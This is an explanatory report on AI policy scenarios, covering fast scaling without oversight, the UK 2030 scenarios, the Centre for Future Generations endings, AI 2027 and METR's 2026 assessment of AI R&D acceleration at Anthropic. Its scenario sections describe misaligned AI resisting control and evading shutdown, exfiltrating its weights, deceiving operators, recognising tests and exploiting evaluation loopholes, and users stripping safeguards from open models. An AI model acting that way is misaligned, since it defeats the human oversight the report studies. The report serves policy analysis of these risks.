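# Fast AI scaling without oversight: how it could cause systemic harm, and how planners weigh it against governed futures

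## What do "scaling without oversight" and "systemic harm" mean?

Fast AI scaling without oversight is one future that AI policy planners consider. In it, the most capable AI systems improve and spread quickly, while nobody outside the companies that build them can reliably inspect, test or stop them. The main worry is systemic harm, which is a failure that spreads from one firm or service to others until something a whole society depends on stops working. People use both terms loosely. "Scaling" can mean at least three things, a country can have some kinds of oversight and lack others, and official definitions of "systemic risk" contradict one another.

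### Frontier AI, agents and open-weight models

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then write, program or translate without being designed separately for each task. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term in much the same way. A frontier system from 2024 is ordinary in 2026, but it can still do whatever it could do in 2024, including anything dangerous. Few organisations work at the frontier, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

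An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code or browsing websites, with little human direction. Bengio and colleagues rate agent failures as riskier than chatbot failures because an agent may act before a person has time to notice the mistake, while a chatbot's bad advice can still be caught before anyone follows it.

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs improve. A developer can keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. If the developer publishes the weights instead, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Researchers and smaller firms benefit considerably from these models. But the developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and they can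 run it unmonitored.

### Three kinds of scaling

Developers scale computing power when they buy more chips and build larger data centres. Capability scales when systems manage harder or longer tasks, and deployment scales when more people and organisations use the systems and hand them more work. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five possible futures for British policymakers, contains a figure for each:

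- Capital spending by the largest technology firms, a rough stand-in for computing power, more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.
- The length of software task that a frontier model completes about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, on measurements by the research organisation METR. This length, counted in the time a skilled person would need, is the model's time horizon.
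- ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

The second figure needs the most caution. It applies to tasks with checkable answers, at a success rate too low for any employer to accept from a person. The Government Office for Science warns against taking it to mean that AI can work as autonomously on messier tasks.

The three kinds of growth can happen at different rates. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing power during use. A regulator who counted only the computing power used in the initial training would miss part of the growth. Deployment can lag behind capability if laws, costs or distrust hold buyers back. It can also grow faster than capability. In one of the British scenarios, capability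 progress slows after 2028 while cheap open-weight models spread, and misuse spreads with them.

The difference between capability and deployment matters for systemic harm. A highly capable system that no hospital uses cannot close a hospital by breaking down, though it could still help someone attack one. "Fast scaling" without a qualifier means rapid growth in all three.

### The five functions of oversight

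Oversight means that someone other than the developer has the power to see, test and stop the building and use of an AI system, and to hold those responsible to account. A company's own safety team doesn't count, however good it is, and neither does a safety policy that the company can rewrite. Much current practice therefore falls outside this definition. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues still describe risk management as largely voluntary.

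The power to oversee AI has five functions: seeing what developers build, testing it, stopping it, responding to incidents, and imposing liability afterwards. A law may provide only some of these. In the EU's AI Act, for example, the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* limit where several of the Act's terms apply.

Oversight starts with knowing that a system exists. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an official relying only on that definition would learn of a new system late. Lawmakers partly closed this gap in Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. According to the text on the website AI Act Documents, some purely internal uses of a developer's own model are exempt from the obligations, but the exemption doesn't cover models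 with systemic risk.

Outside testing falls under what the Act calls "conformity assessment", which can involve an independent body that tests, certifies and inspects. The definition applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, but not to general-purpose models as such. Even testers with a right to test a model may miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

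Authority to stop a system can come too late. In Article 3, "recall" means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, or taking it out of service or disabling it there. "Withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Neither term covers halting a training run. With an open-weight model, a recall order might bind the publisher, but downloaded copies would still work.

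Incident response depends on what counts as an incident. The European Commission's text defines a "serious incident" as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent escapes its test environment and engineers catch it before it does any of these things, the event falls outside the definition, even though an investigator would want to know about it.

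Liability means that injured people can make somebody pay compensation. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but neither liability nor compensation is among them. Conversely, a country could have no AI statute but have ordinary courts that award damages to people injured by an AI system. Nobody there would have seen, tested or stopped the system before it injured them.

"Unregulated" is a matter of degree. Oversight can reasonably be called weak if a developer can build and release a frontier system without any outsider being able to discover a serious danger and act on it in time. By this standard, a country might pass a long AI law and still have weak oversight.

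### Systemic harm

Financial authorities have spent longer on this concept than anyone in AI policy. After the crash of 2007–2009 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board wrote a definition for the G20 governments. In the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), a systemic event is a disruption to the flow of financial services that meets two conditions:

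1. It results from damage to all or part of the financial system.
2. It could have serious negative consequences for the real economy, meaning the production and purchase of ordinary goods and services.

On this definition, even a collapse in asset prices that makes millions of people poorer is systemic only if it disrupts some financial service, for instance by weakening banks until they lend less.

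IMF, BIS and FSB staff give three criteria for judging how much an institution matters to the system. Size is the volume of services it provides. Substitutability is the extent to which others could provide the same services if it failed. Interconnectedness is the strength of its links to the rest of the system, which can spread its distress to others. Small institutions can matter as a group if they get into trouble at the same time. The staff don't divide institutions sharply into systemic and non-systemic, because importance is a matter of degree and changes with the state of the economy.

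The definition also applies outside banking, to services such as electricity, payments and medical care. In general, systemic harm starts with one party and spreads to others through shared dependence or connection until a function that society relies on fails.

Systemic harm differs in kind from a local disaster, and is not always deadlier. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, but it was local because its victims were those the gas reached. In the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the damage spread through credit and confidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) recounts that panic at its height made market participants unwilling to carry out even routine transactions. A sound business with no part in the original bad loans could be unable to borrow.

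The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firms that build on it.

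Both definitions involve spread and wide consequences, but they differ on where the danger begins and what has to fail. If most of a country's hospitals ran their admissions on an old, mediocre AI model and a faulty update stopped admissions at all of them, a financial regulator would recognise this as a systemic failure. The Act's definition would not cover it, because the failure doesn't depend on frontier capabilities. If a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen, the foreseeable harm to public health could bring that risk under the Act's definition even while every bank, hospital and power station was still running.

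The two meanings are closest in Recital 110, also on AI Act Documents, which mentions a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community. Another EU law uses the financial meaning, so the two laws give the same term different meanings. The Banque centrale du Luxembourg's *Main concepts* gives the financial definition from the rules that established the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial stability. That definition closely matches the one written for the G20.

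Bengio and colleagues add a third meaning, nearly the reverse of the AI Act's. For them, systemic risks come from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, not directly from what the models can do. Their examples are lost jobs and weakened human judgement. These effects could become systemic harm in the general sense only if they caused a function that society relies on to fail. The general sense is the most useful of the four for comparing futures because it specifies an outcome and leaves the cause open, so the same test applies to misuse, a malfunctioning agent and gradual dependence on AI.

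### Four combinations

Scenario planners call a factor a critical uncertainty when it greatly affects the outcome and nobody knows which way it will go. The pace of scaling and the strength of oversight are both critical uncertainties, and together they give four combinations.

| | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast scaling** | Outsiders can check and halt new systems, but have little time to do it | Capability and dependence grow before outsiders can check either. **This is the future under examination.** |
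| **Slow scaling** | Outsiders have both the power and the time to learn from mistakes | Few outsiders can intervene, but problems build up more gradually |

The grid is a simplification that does not appear in the British exercise. The Government Office for Science uses six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution of access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Security is the closest to oversight, but it describes a result, which is whether AI systems stay under control and how far malicious people exploit them. A future could score well on security through careful developers or luck, without any outside authority. The British scenarios also leave out UK government intervention so that officials can test policies against them.

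The two axes are not fully independent either, because faster scaling leaves less time to collect evidence about each new system. An inspectorate that needs six months per system offers strong oversight if a new frontier system appears every two years, but the same inspectorate with the same legal powers belongs in the right-hand column if one appears every two months.

### Scenarios and forecasts

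A scenario is a coherent account of a possible future that planners use to test their plans. It is not a prediction. A forecast states what will happen, or how likely something is, and events can prove it wrong. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a Government Office for Science handbook, forecasting models mostly project past trends forward using a fixed picture of how the world works, and they become less reliable over long periods because the world changes. Scenario work starts from the possibility of such change.

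The five British scenarios therefore carry no probabilities. They are not mutually exclusive, since the real future may mix several of them or move from one to another, so adding up their probabilities would be meaningless. A scenario should be judged by whether it is internally consistent and exposes a weakness in somebody's plan.

Planners still need words for how seriously to take a given future. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) sets out a widely used vocabulary and traces it to work by Norman Henchey in 1978 and by Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold in 1994. Possible futures might happen, perhaps with the help of knowledge nobody has yet, as with warp drive. Plausible futures could happen given how the world is now understood to work. Probable futures are likely, usually because current trends lead there. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future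 is also possible. Preferable futures are the ones people think ought to happen, and they can be anything from probable to wildly unlikely.

All four labels are judgements made in the present, and they can change. The Apollo 11 moon landing started as "preposterous" and passed through most of Voros's categories before it became history. In a comment on the same page, John Verdon objects to "probable" in particular. He argues that probability makes sense for a die because everyone knows its six possible outcomes in advance, but there is no such list for futures. This objection goes too far if it would forbid every rough judgement of likelihood, but it has force for a technology with no record of comparable cases to count.

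Fast scaling without oversight is at least plausible, because it requires only that rapid growth continue and that people fail to build outside checks that work. Whether it is also probable depends on evidence about both trends, not on how vividly someone describes the scenario.

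## Which scenario exercises describe this future, and what do they set against it?

Several groups of planners have described a future in which AI scales fast and no outsider can reliably check it. One example is Take-Off, from the British government's five scenarios for 2030. In it, AI systems outperform human experts at almost everything, the United States and China race each other, and the leading system has goals nobody intended. The same set includes a safer future, Augmented Growth, in which allied countries agree on safety standards. In Open Frontier, another of the five, progress slows but serious harm still happens.

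Such stories are weak evidence about what oversight achieves, because the planners decided which outcomes go together before they wrote them.

### How the British planners built their scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out the method. Officials produced this first set quickly in 2023, to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The work had four steps:

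1. The team listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
2. They turned each one into an axis with a plausible but extreme outcome at either end. At the safe end of the safety axis, for example, people put AI into critical systems only where they have confidence in the safeguards. At the other end, they put it there because it is useful, and developers release systems into new settings before fully evaluating them.
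3. Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against the outcomes on the other axes and struck out combinations that looked implausible or incoherent. Thirteen survived, and experts voted to help choose the final five.
4. The team wrote a narrative for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on every axis, which restored some of the detail that the two-ended axes had removed.

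Planners call the third step morphological analysis, and it strongly affects which scenarios remain. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes have 2³ possible combinations. If the experts had decided that very capable AI could never be safe, none of the scenarios would have included AI that was both. The final vote favoured scenarios that were diverse and interesting, not necessarily likely.

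The team also left out benign futures on purpose. Most of the experts they consulted thought good outcomes would require government action, which the scenarios exclude. As a result, none of the first five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation. The report briefly sketches a positive future but doesn't score it or include it in the set.

### The AI "Wild West"

The best-known scenario with weak control in the first set is the AI "Wild West". Its AI is only moderately advanced, scoring 3 for capability. The scenario also scores 5 for access, 2 for safety, 3 for use and 2 for cooperation. Its problems come from the number of different systems and the number of people running them.

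In the Government Office for Science scenario, the turning points come in 2025. Criminals start selling add-ons for open-source language models, tailored to phishing and identity theft. New social and commercial platforms open before their owners have worked out how to moderate them. Authoritarian states begin to market cheap, capable AI products abroad, and some British firms find them useful.

In this scenario, by 2030 anyone can clone a voice or produce text that readers can't distinguish from a person's. Organised criminals run scams at high volume, foreign states steal trade secrets, and losses from fraud slow the economy. The large AI companies have fairly effective safety systems, but these do little about tools that other people build and run. Police and regulators are so busy with the immediate crisis that governments struggle to agree on anything longer-term.

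Much of this harm is widespread but not clearly systemic. A million separate frauds are local harms unless they cause something shared to fail, such as a payment system that people stop trusting.

The first set also includes a faster scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, rated 5 for capability, 5 for access and 1 for safety. Open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly autonomous agents, which surprises the big laboratories. The laboratories catch up within weeks, but attackers have already used the agents by then and keep them afterwards. Attacks on infrastructure and public services follow, and by 2030 intelligence agencies learn that terrorist groups are using the tools to develop biological weapons. This scenario is closer to fast scaling without oversight than the "Wild West" is, because capability jumps and nobody can recall the systems.

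### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science kept the method for the June 2026 set but rewrote the scenarios. It separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what happens to their jobs, and it renamed "safety" as "security". Four of the five scenarios are based on the old ones. The team added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance the picture of risks and opportunities.

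| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the numbered headings of the narratives. The written chart descriptions differ slightly, with Augmented Growth scoring 5 for cooperation in its heading but "around 4" in its chart description. The scale is also relative, so a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

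### Take-Off

Take-Off begins when AI systems automate AI research. Each generation then helps build the next, and progress accelerates. This process is called recursive self-improvement when AI systems design and train more capable successors without human work. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and decades of scientific advances arrive within a few years.

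By then the leading American companies have joined a partnership with the US government, which controls access to the best systems. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. The US government uses the newest systems first. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

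During training, the leading system acquires the goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and its operators don't notice. Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its operators did not intend. One warning sign is a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy its own weights to an outside server. But the system is good at deception, so each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work, and its internal reasoning is too opaque to verify.

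The people in charge dismiss the concerns, partly because of this deception and partly because they are in a race. They give the AI significant control over critical systems. Humans still sign off on the most important decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

In the Take-Off scenario, unemployment in 2030 is above recession levels, but the economy is growing as fast as it did in the post-war boom. A minister who looked only at growth that year might think things were going well. The catastrophe has not happened by then, and the scenario mostly describes exposure to systemic harm. The Government Office for Science places the worst damage in its outlook to 2040, in which the system could disrupt national infrastructure or use its scientific abilities to cause harm, and in the extreme case could threaten human existence.

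Government is also heavily involved in Take-Off, but nobody other than the developer oversees the AI, because the US government has become a partner in the development and has its own reasons to hurry. AI can therefore be under state control without independent oversight.

### Open Frontier

Open Frontier is the 2026 version of the "Wild West", with its capability score lowered from 3 to 1. Conflict in East Asia disrupts the chip supply, and progress slows after 2028. Computing power is scarce, so businesses turn to open-weight models that need less of it and are now nearly as good as the private ones.

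The shift lowers the leading developers' market value in 2028 and sets off a wider market correction. Investment cuts then slow safety research. By 2030, American, European and Chinese suppliers compete on price, and Chinese systems are the default outside the US and Europe. Western regulators have little influence over them.

People can inspect open models more thoroughly, and developers have made some progress in making them behave as intended. But users can strip out the safeguards, and attack generally outpaces defence. States and criminal groups automate hacking campaigns that last weeks, and some disrupt critical infrastructure.

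In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems through misalignment, sabotage or a failure that cascades from one agent to another. Some of these rogue systems run vast numbers of copies, gather resources, evade attempts to shut them down and cause service outages. This part of the scenario comes closest to systemic harm because the outages can affect people who never used the agent that caused them.

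The scenario also has benefits. AI is cheap, small firms can adapt it, productivity rises considerably, and countries such as Britain depend less on a few American companies. An official who restricted open-weight models to prevent the harm would give up some of these benefits.

### Augmented Growth

Augmented Growth is the British scenario closest to a governed future. Its AI can do most of what a remote office worker does, including tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. It is less capable than the AI in Take-Off but far more capable than the AI in Open Frontier.

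The scenario begins with dangerous real-world incidents, including malicious use and malfunctions. These spur technical work on making systems behave as intended and lead governments to cooperate. Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, then agree on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. Defensive AI stops most large-scale attacks.

People stay involved in most tasks, for legal, social and practical reasons and because there isn't enough computing power to automate everything. Unemployment is stable, real wages rise, and economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s.

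Augmented Growth has problems despite its two top scores. Countries comply only partly with the wider international rules, compliance is hard to verify, and suspicion is growing that some governments are cheating. Many workers can no longer do their jobs properly when the AI fails. The Government Office for Science adds that long-term security cannot be assured, because dangerous systems could still spread. Planners who compare Take-Off with Augmented Growth are therefore comparing it with a future that has these problems and comes about only after people have been hurt.

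### Scenarios with the same capability but different security

The table contains two pairs of scenarios with equal capability, and they are more informative than the contrast between the extremes.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and in both, investment cuts hold back safety research, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep up with attackers, and organisations give AI limited access and autonomy. In Open Frontier, powerful open-weight models are widely available, and many firms let AI systems act with less supervision. On this account, slowing the frontier would not be enough to prevent serious harm, because the risk would also depend on how widely people can obtain AI and how much they let it do.

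Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability and have similar security scores (5 and 4), but Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation while Transformation Economy scores 1. Transformation Economy has fairly high security with little international agreement. In that scenario, two American companies supply the leading systems that most users rely on, and technical research has made those systems behave largely as their operators intend. Open-weight models are about 18 months behind, though they still give attackers significant help.

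This is hard to reconcile with the planners' own view, in their background analysis, that no country can guarantee security alone and that security requires internationally agreed standards. Perhaps 4 is the most that technical progress can achieve without agreement, and the last point requires cooperation, but nothing in the scenarios confirms this or rules it out.

A scenario can score 4 for security and still expose society to systemic harm, because the score leaves out most of the effects of everyone depending on two suppliers. In Transformation Economy, businesses rapidly build AI into payment systems and other critical infrastructure, so a successful cyberattack could do more damage. People overrule AI less and less often. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

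### The assumptions behind the scores

All of these patterns reflect the planners' assumptions, not findings about how AI behaves. The Government Office for Science is fairly open about this and lists the links it expects between the axes in an annex. It expects safety measures to lag behind capability, and to lag further when capability improves faster. It also expects rivalry between countries to encourage a disregard for security. Take-Off combines fast progress, rivalry and poor security in line with these assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence that the three belong together.

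The combination could easily have been different, as the first set shows. In that set, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scores 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In it, a company releases a system that it says matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. The system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises that they are testing it. For 2026 the planners merged this scenario with Unpredictable Advanced AI to make Take-Off, and lowered the safety score from 4 to 1. They say the new score fits the scenario's themes better.

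The planners left UK policy intervention out of the scenarios, which limits what a reader can conclude. A key finding of the exercise is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm without government intervention. This may well be true, but comparing the five scenarios can't establish it, because none of them shows Take-Off with British regulators stepping in. The rule is also hard to apply consistently, since Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and the allied standards in Augmented Growth presumably involve some British policy. Including Take-Off as one of five scenarios doesn't mean it has a one-in-five chance of happening.

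Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set to test plans for health and care, and picked Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three have advanced AI. That is reasonable for a ministry asking how to use powerful systems, but it leaves out Open Frontier, where less capable AI helps attackers disrupt critical infrastructure. Hospitals would have good reason to prepare for such attacks.

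### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated AI research drives rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI.

These are based on nine yes-or-no conditions, which could combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The conditions are more exact than the British scores. In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations counts AI research as automated if agents could speed up the whole process at least threefold. An international safety agreement counts only if it is binding, restricts the development of dangerous models, and includes at least 20 countries or regions, among them the US, the EU and China. An observer could check in 2030 whether such an agreement existed, which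 is harder to do with a score like "cooperation: 5".

Even with exact definitions, the team had to use judgement in choosing scenarios. They discarded combinations that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They also left out a future with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. They say they did not consider this unlikely, but they wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought misuse mattered more for policymakers. Someone who read only the finished stories could easily conclude that open-weight models lead to disaster.

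The two exercises disagree about how much misalignment matters if AI has not automated AI research. The Centre for Future Generations treats it as a less critical concern in that case. The British planners include rogue systems that evade shutdown in Open Frontier, a scenario where AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. Either view is defensible, and a government that planned from only one set of scenarios would adopt its view without noticing.

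In the scenario called Plateau, much depends on a single technical result. Progress stalls, funding dries up, and in 2027 the fictional company FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run. In the ending "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash, people get time to adapt, and large organisations improve their defences against cybercrime.

In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later a rival, OmniAI, publishes the weights of a comparable model with built-in protection against malicious retraining, but withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Volunteers soon write their own version. By December a research group has broken the protection without making the model worse, and uncensored copies spread. Ransomware overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

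The US, the EU and China ban open publication of models above a certain training size only after the attacks, just as rules follow the damage in Augmented Growth. Copies already released stay in circulation. Governments had a decent reason not to act sooner, because open-weight models let public services use AI while keeping sensitive data under their own control.

The think tank's Big AI scenario covers the opposite risk. A series of deepfake crises pushes the US towards restricting open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few firms take over the market. In one ending, those firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them. So restricting open models might reduce misuse but make the remaining developers harder to oversee.

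### AI 2027 and other exercises

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed story of this kind, *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival closes in. Staff find evidence that their most advanced system is misaligned, and the story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the company and the government keep going, and later systems take control and eventually kill nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the decision-makers restrict the suspect system, bring in outside researchers and build successors that people can understand better. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

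Both endings start from the same capability and the same rivalry, and they differ mainly because of one decision about whether to stop. The British scenarios have no such branch. But the story's writers chose what would follow from each decision, so it illustrates an argument for slowing down and can't test it. They also say they don't recommend the slowdown ending.

*AI 2027* gives dates and quantities, so readers can check its early chapters. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted, and that most of the others were about on schedule. This grading covers the speed of the run-up and doesn't yet show whether either ending would follow.

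Other exercises vary fewer factors. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s capability scenarios for 2030, progress slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates sharply, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. These resemble the three capability trajectories behind the British set, and the scenarios themselves do not specify who oversees the systems. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, has worked on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank.

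The similarities between these exercises are weaker confirmation than they seem, because planners who read each other's work and consult many of the same experts can converge on a story without any new evidence for it. Take-Off and the race ending of *AI 2027* both have an arms race, a leaked memo and a misaligned system that people trust for too long. The Centre for Future Generations exchanged ideas with the *AI 2027* team while writing its own scenarios, and it took the British use of morphological analysis as support for using the same technique.

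## How close is the world to this scenario at the end of 2026?

In December 2026, AI is advancing nearly as fast as in this scenario, but some oversight is in place. Capability at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has been growing about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and AI itself is probably the main reason. Outsiders know this because the company chose to show them its records. The European Commission can inspect frontier models and restrict them in the EU market. In the United States, some states require developers to report on their safety work, while the federal government relies mostly on developers' promises.

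### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, worked on the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

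METR received most of what it asked Anthropic for. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR examined Anthropic's records of its systems without testing the systems themselves.

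The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the company's models used to gain 10 points a year, they would now gain 19.

After also considering evidence beyond the benchmarks, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

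METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic staff disagree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

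So far, AI mostly assists researchers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Recursive self-improvement had therefore not begun at Anthropic by October, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

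In informal polls on the office chat system, employees reported a much larger effect, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight. People voted with emoji, and writing code 12 times faster does not shorten the wait for a training run to finish.

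### How firm is the doubling?

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Turning test results into an index also requires assumptions about how hard the tasks are relative to one another, and different assumptions change the size of each step on the index. Under METR's alternative assumptions, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 times, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

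Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. The doubling is therefore better supported for Anthropic than for the industry, although METR had no comparable view of other laboratories' unreleased models. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The index also measures tasks with checkable answers, and the gains may not carry over to messier work. But the estimate could be too low if further automation is already speeding up progress.

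Including unreleased models raises the estimate of the acceleration considerably. In September, Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in the system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Based on released models alone, thezvi concedes, someone could have argued that there was a single jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace.

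Anthropic's public account was also more reassuring than its private one. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

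People outside Anthropic have to take much of this on trust, because the company had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR is worried about.

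The second reason is partly convincing, because explaining what speeds up AI research would presumably help all AI researchers. But it is only a reason not to publish, and would not apply to a government inspector with a duty of secrecy. The United States has no such inspector with a right to the full report.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Some readers thought METR's result implied much more than a doubling. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

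Cotra first distinguishes faster progress from faster researchers. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which use that compute more efficiently. Suppose compute adds *c* to progress each year and better methods add *s*, for a total of *s* + *c*. To double that total while compute grows no faster, methods must add 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times what they added before. Methods must therefore improve three times as fast if the two inputs used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if methods used to contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates that they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

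Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone won't improve methods proportionally faster. Cotra uses a simple economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. If compute stays fixed, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour.

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each later improvement takes more work. Taking this into account, Cotra suggests that AI must now be multiplying Anthropic's research labour by perhaps 10. She says the effect is closer to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day than to giving everyone a team of ten, since teams waste time on coordination.

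The figure of 10 is close to the employees' 12, but the polls are too weak to confirm it. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and compute. If progress in methods grew with the cube root of labour, the same calculation would require 8 to 27 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Each further improvement in AI assistance would then produce less progress. The extrapolation to superintelligence holds only if AI keeps adding research labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and a year of data from one company can't show that it will.

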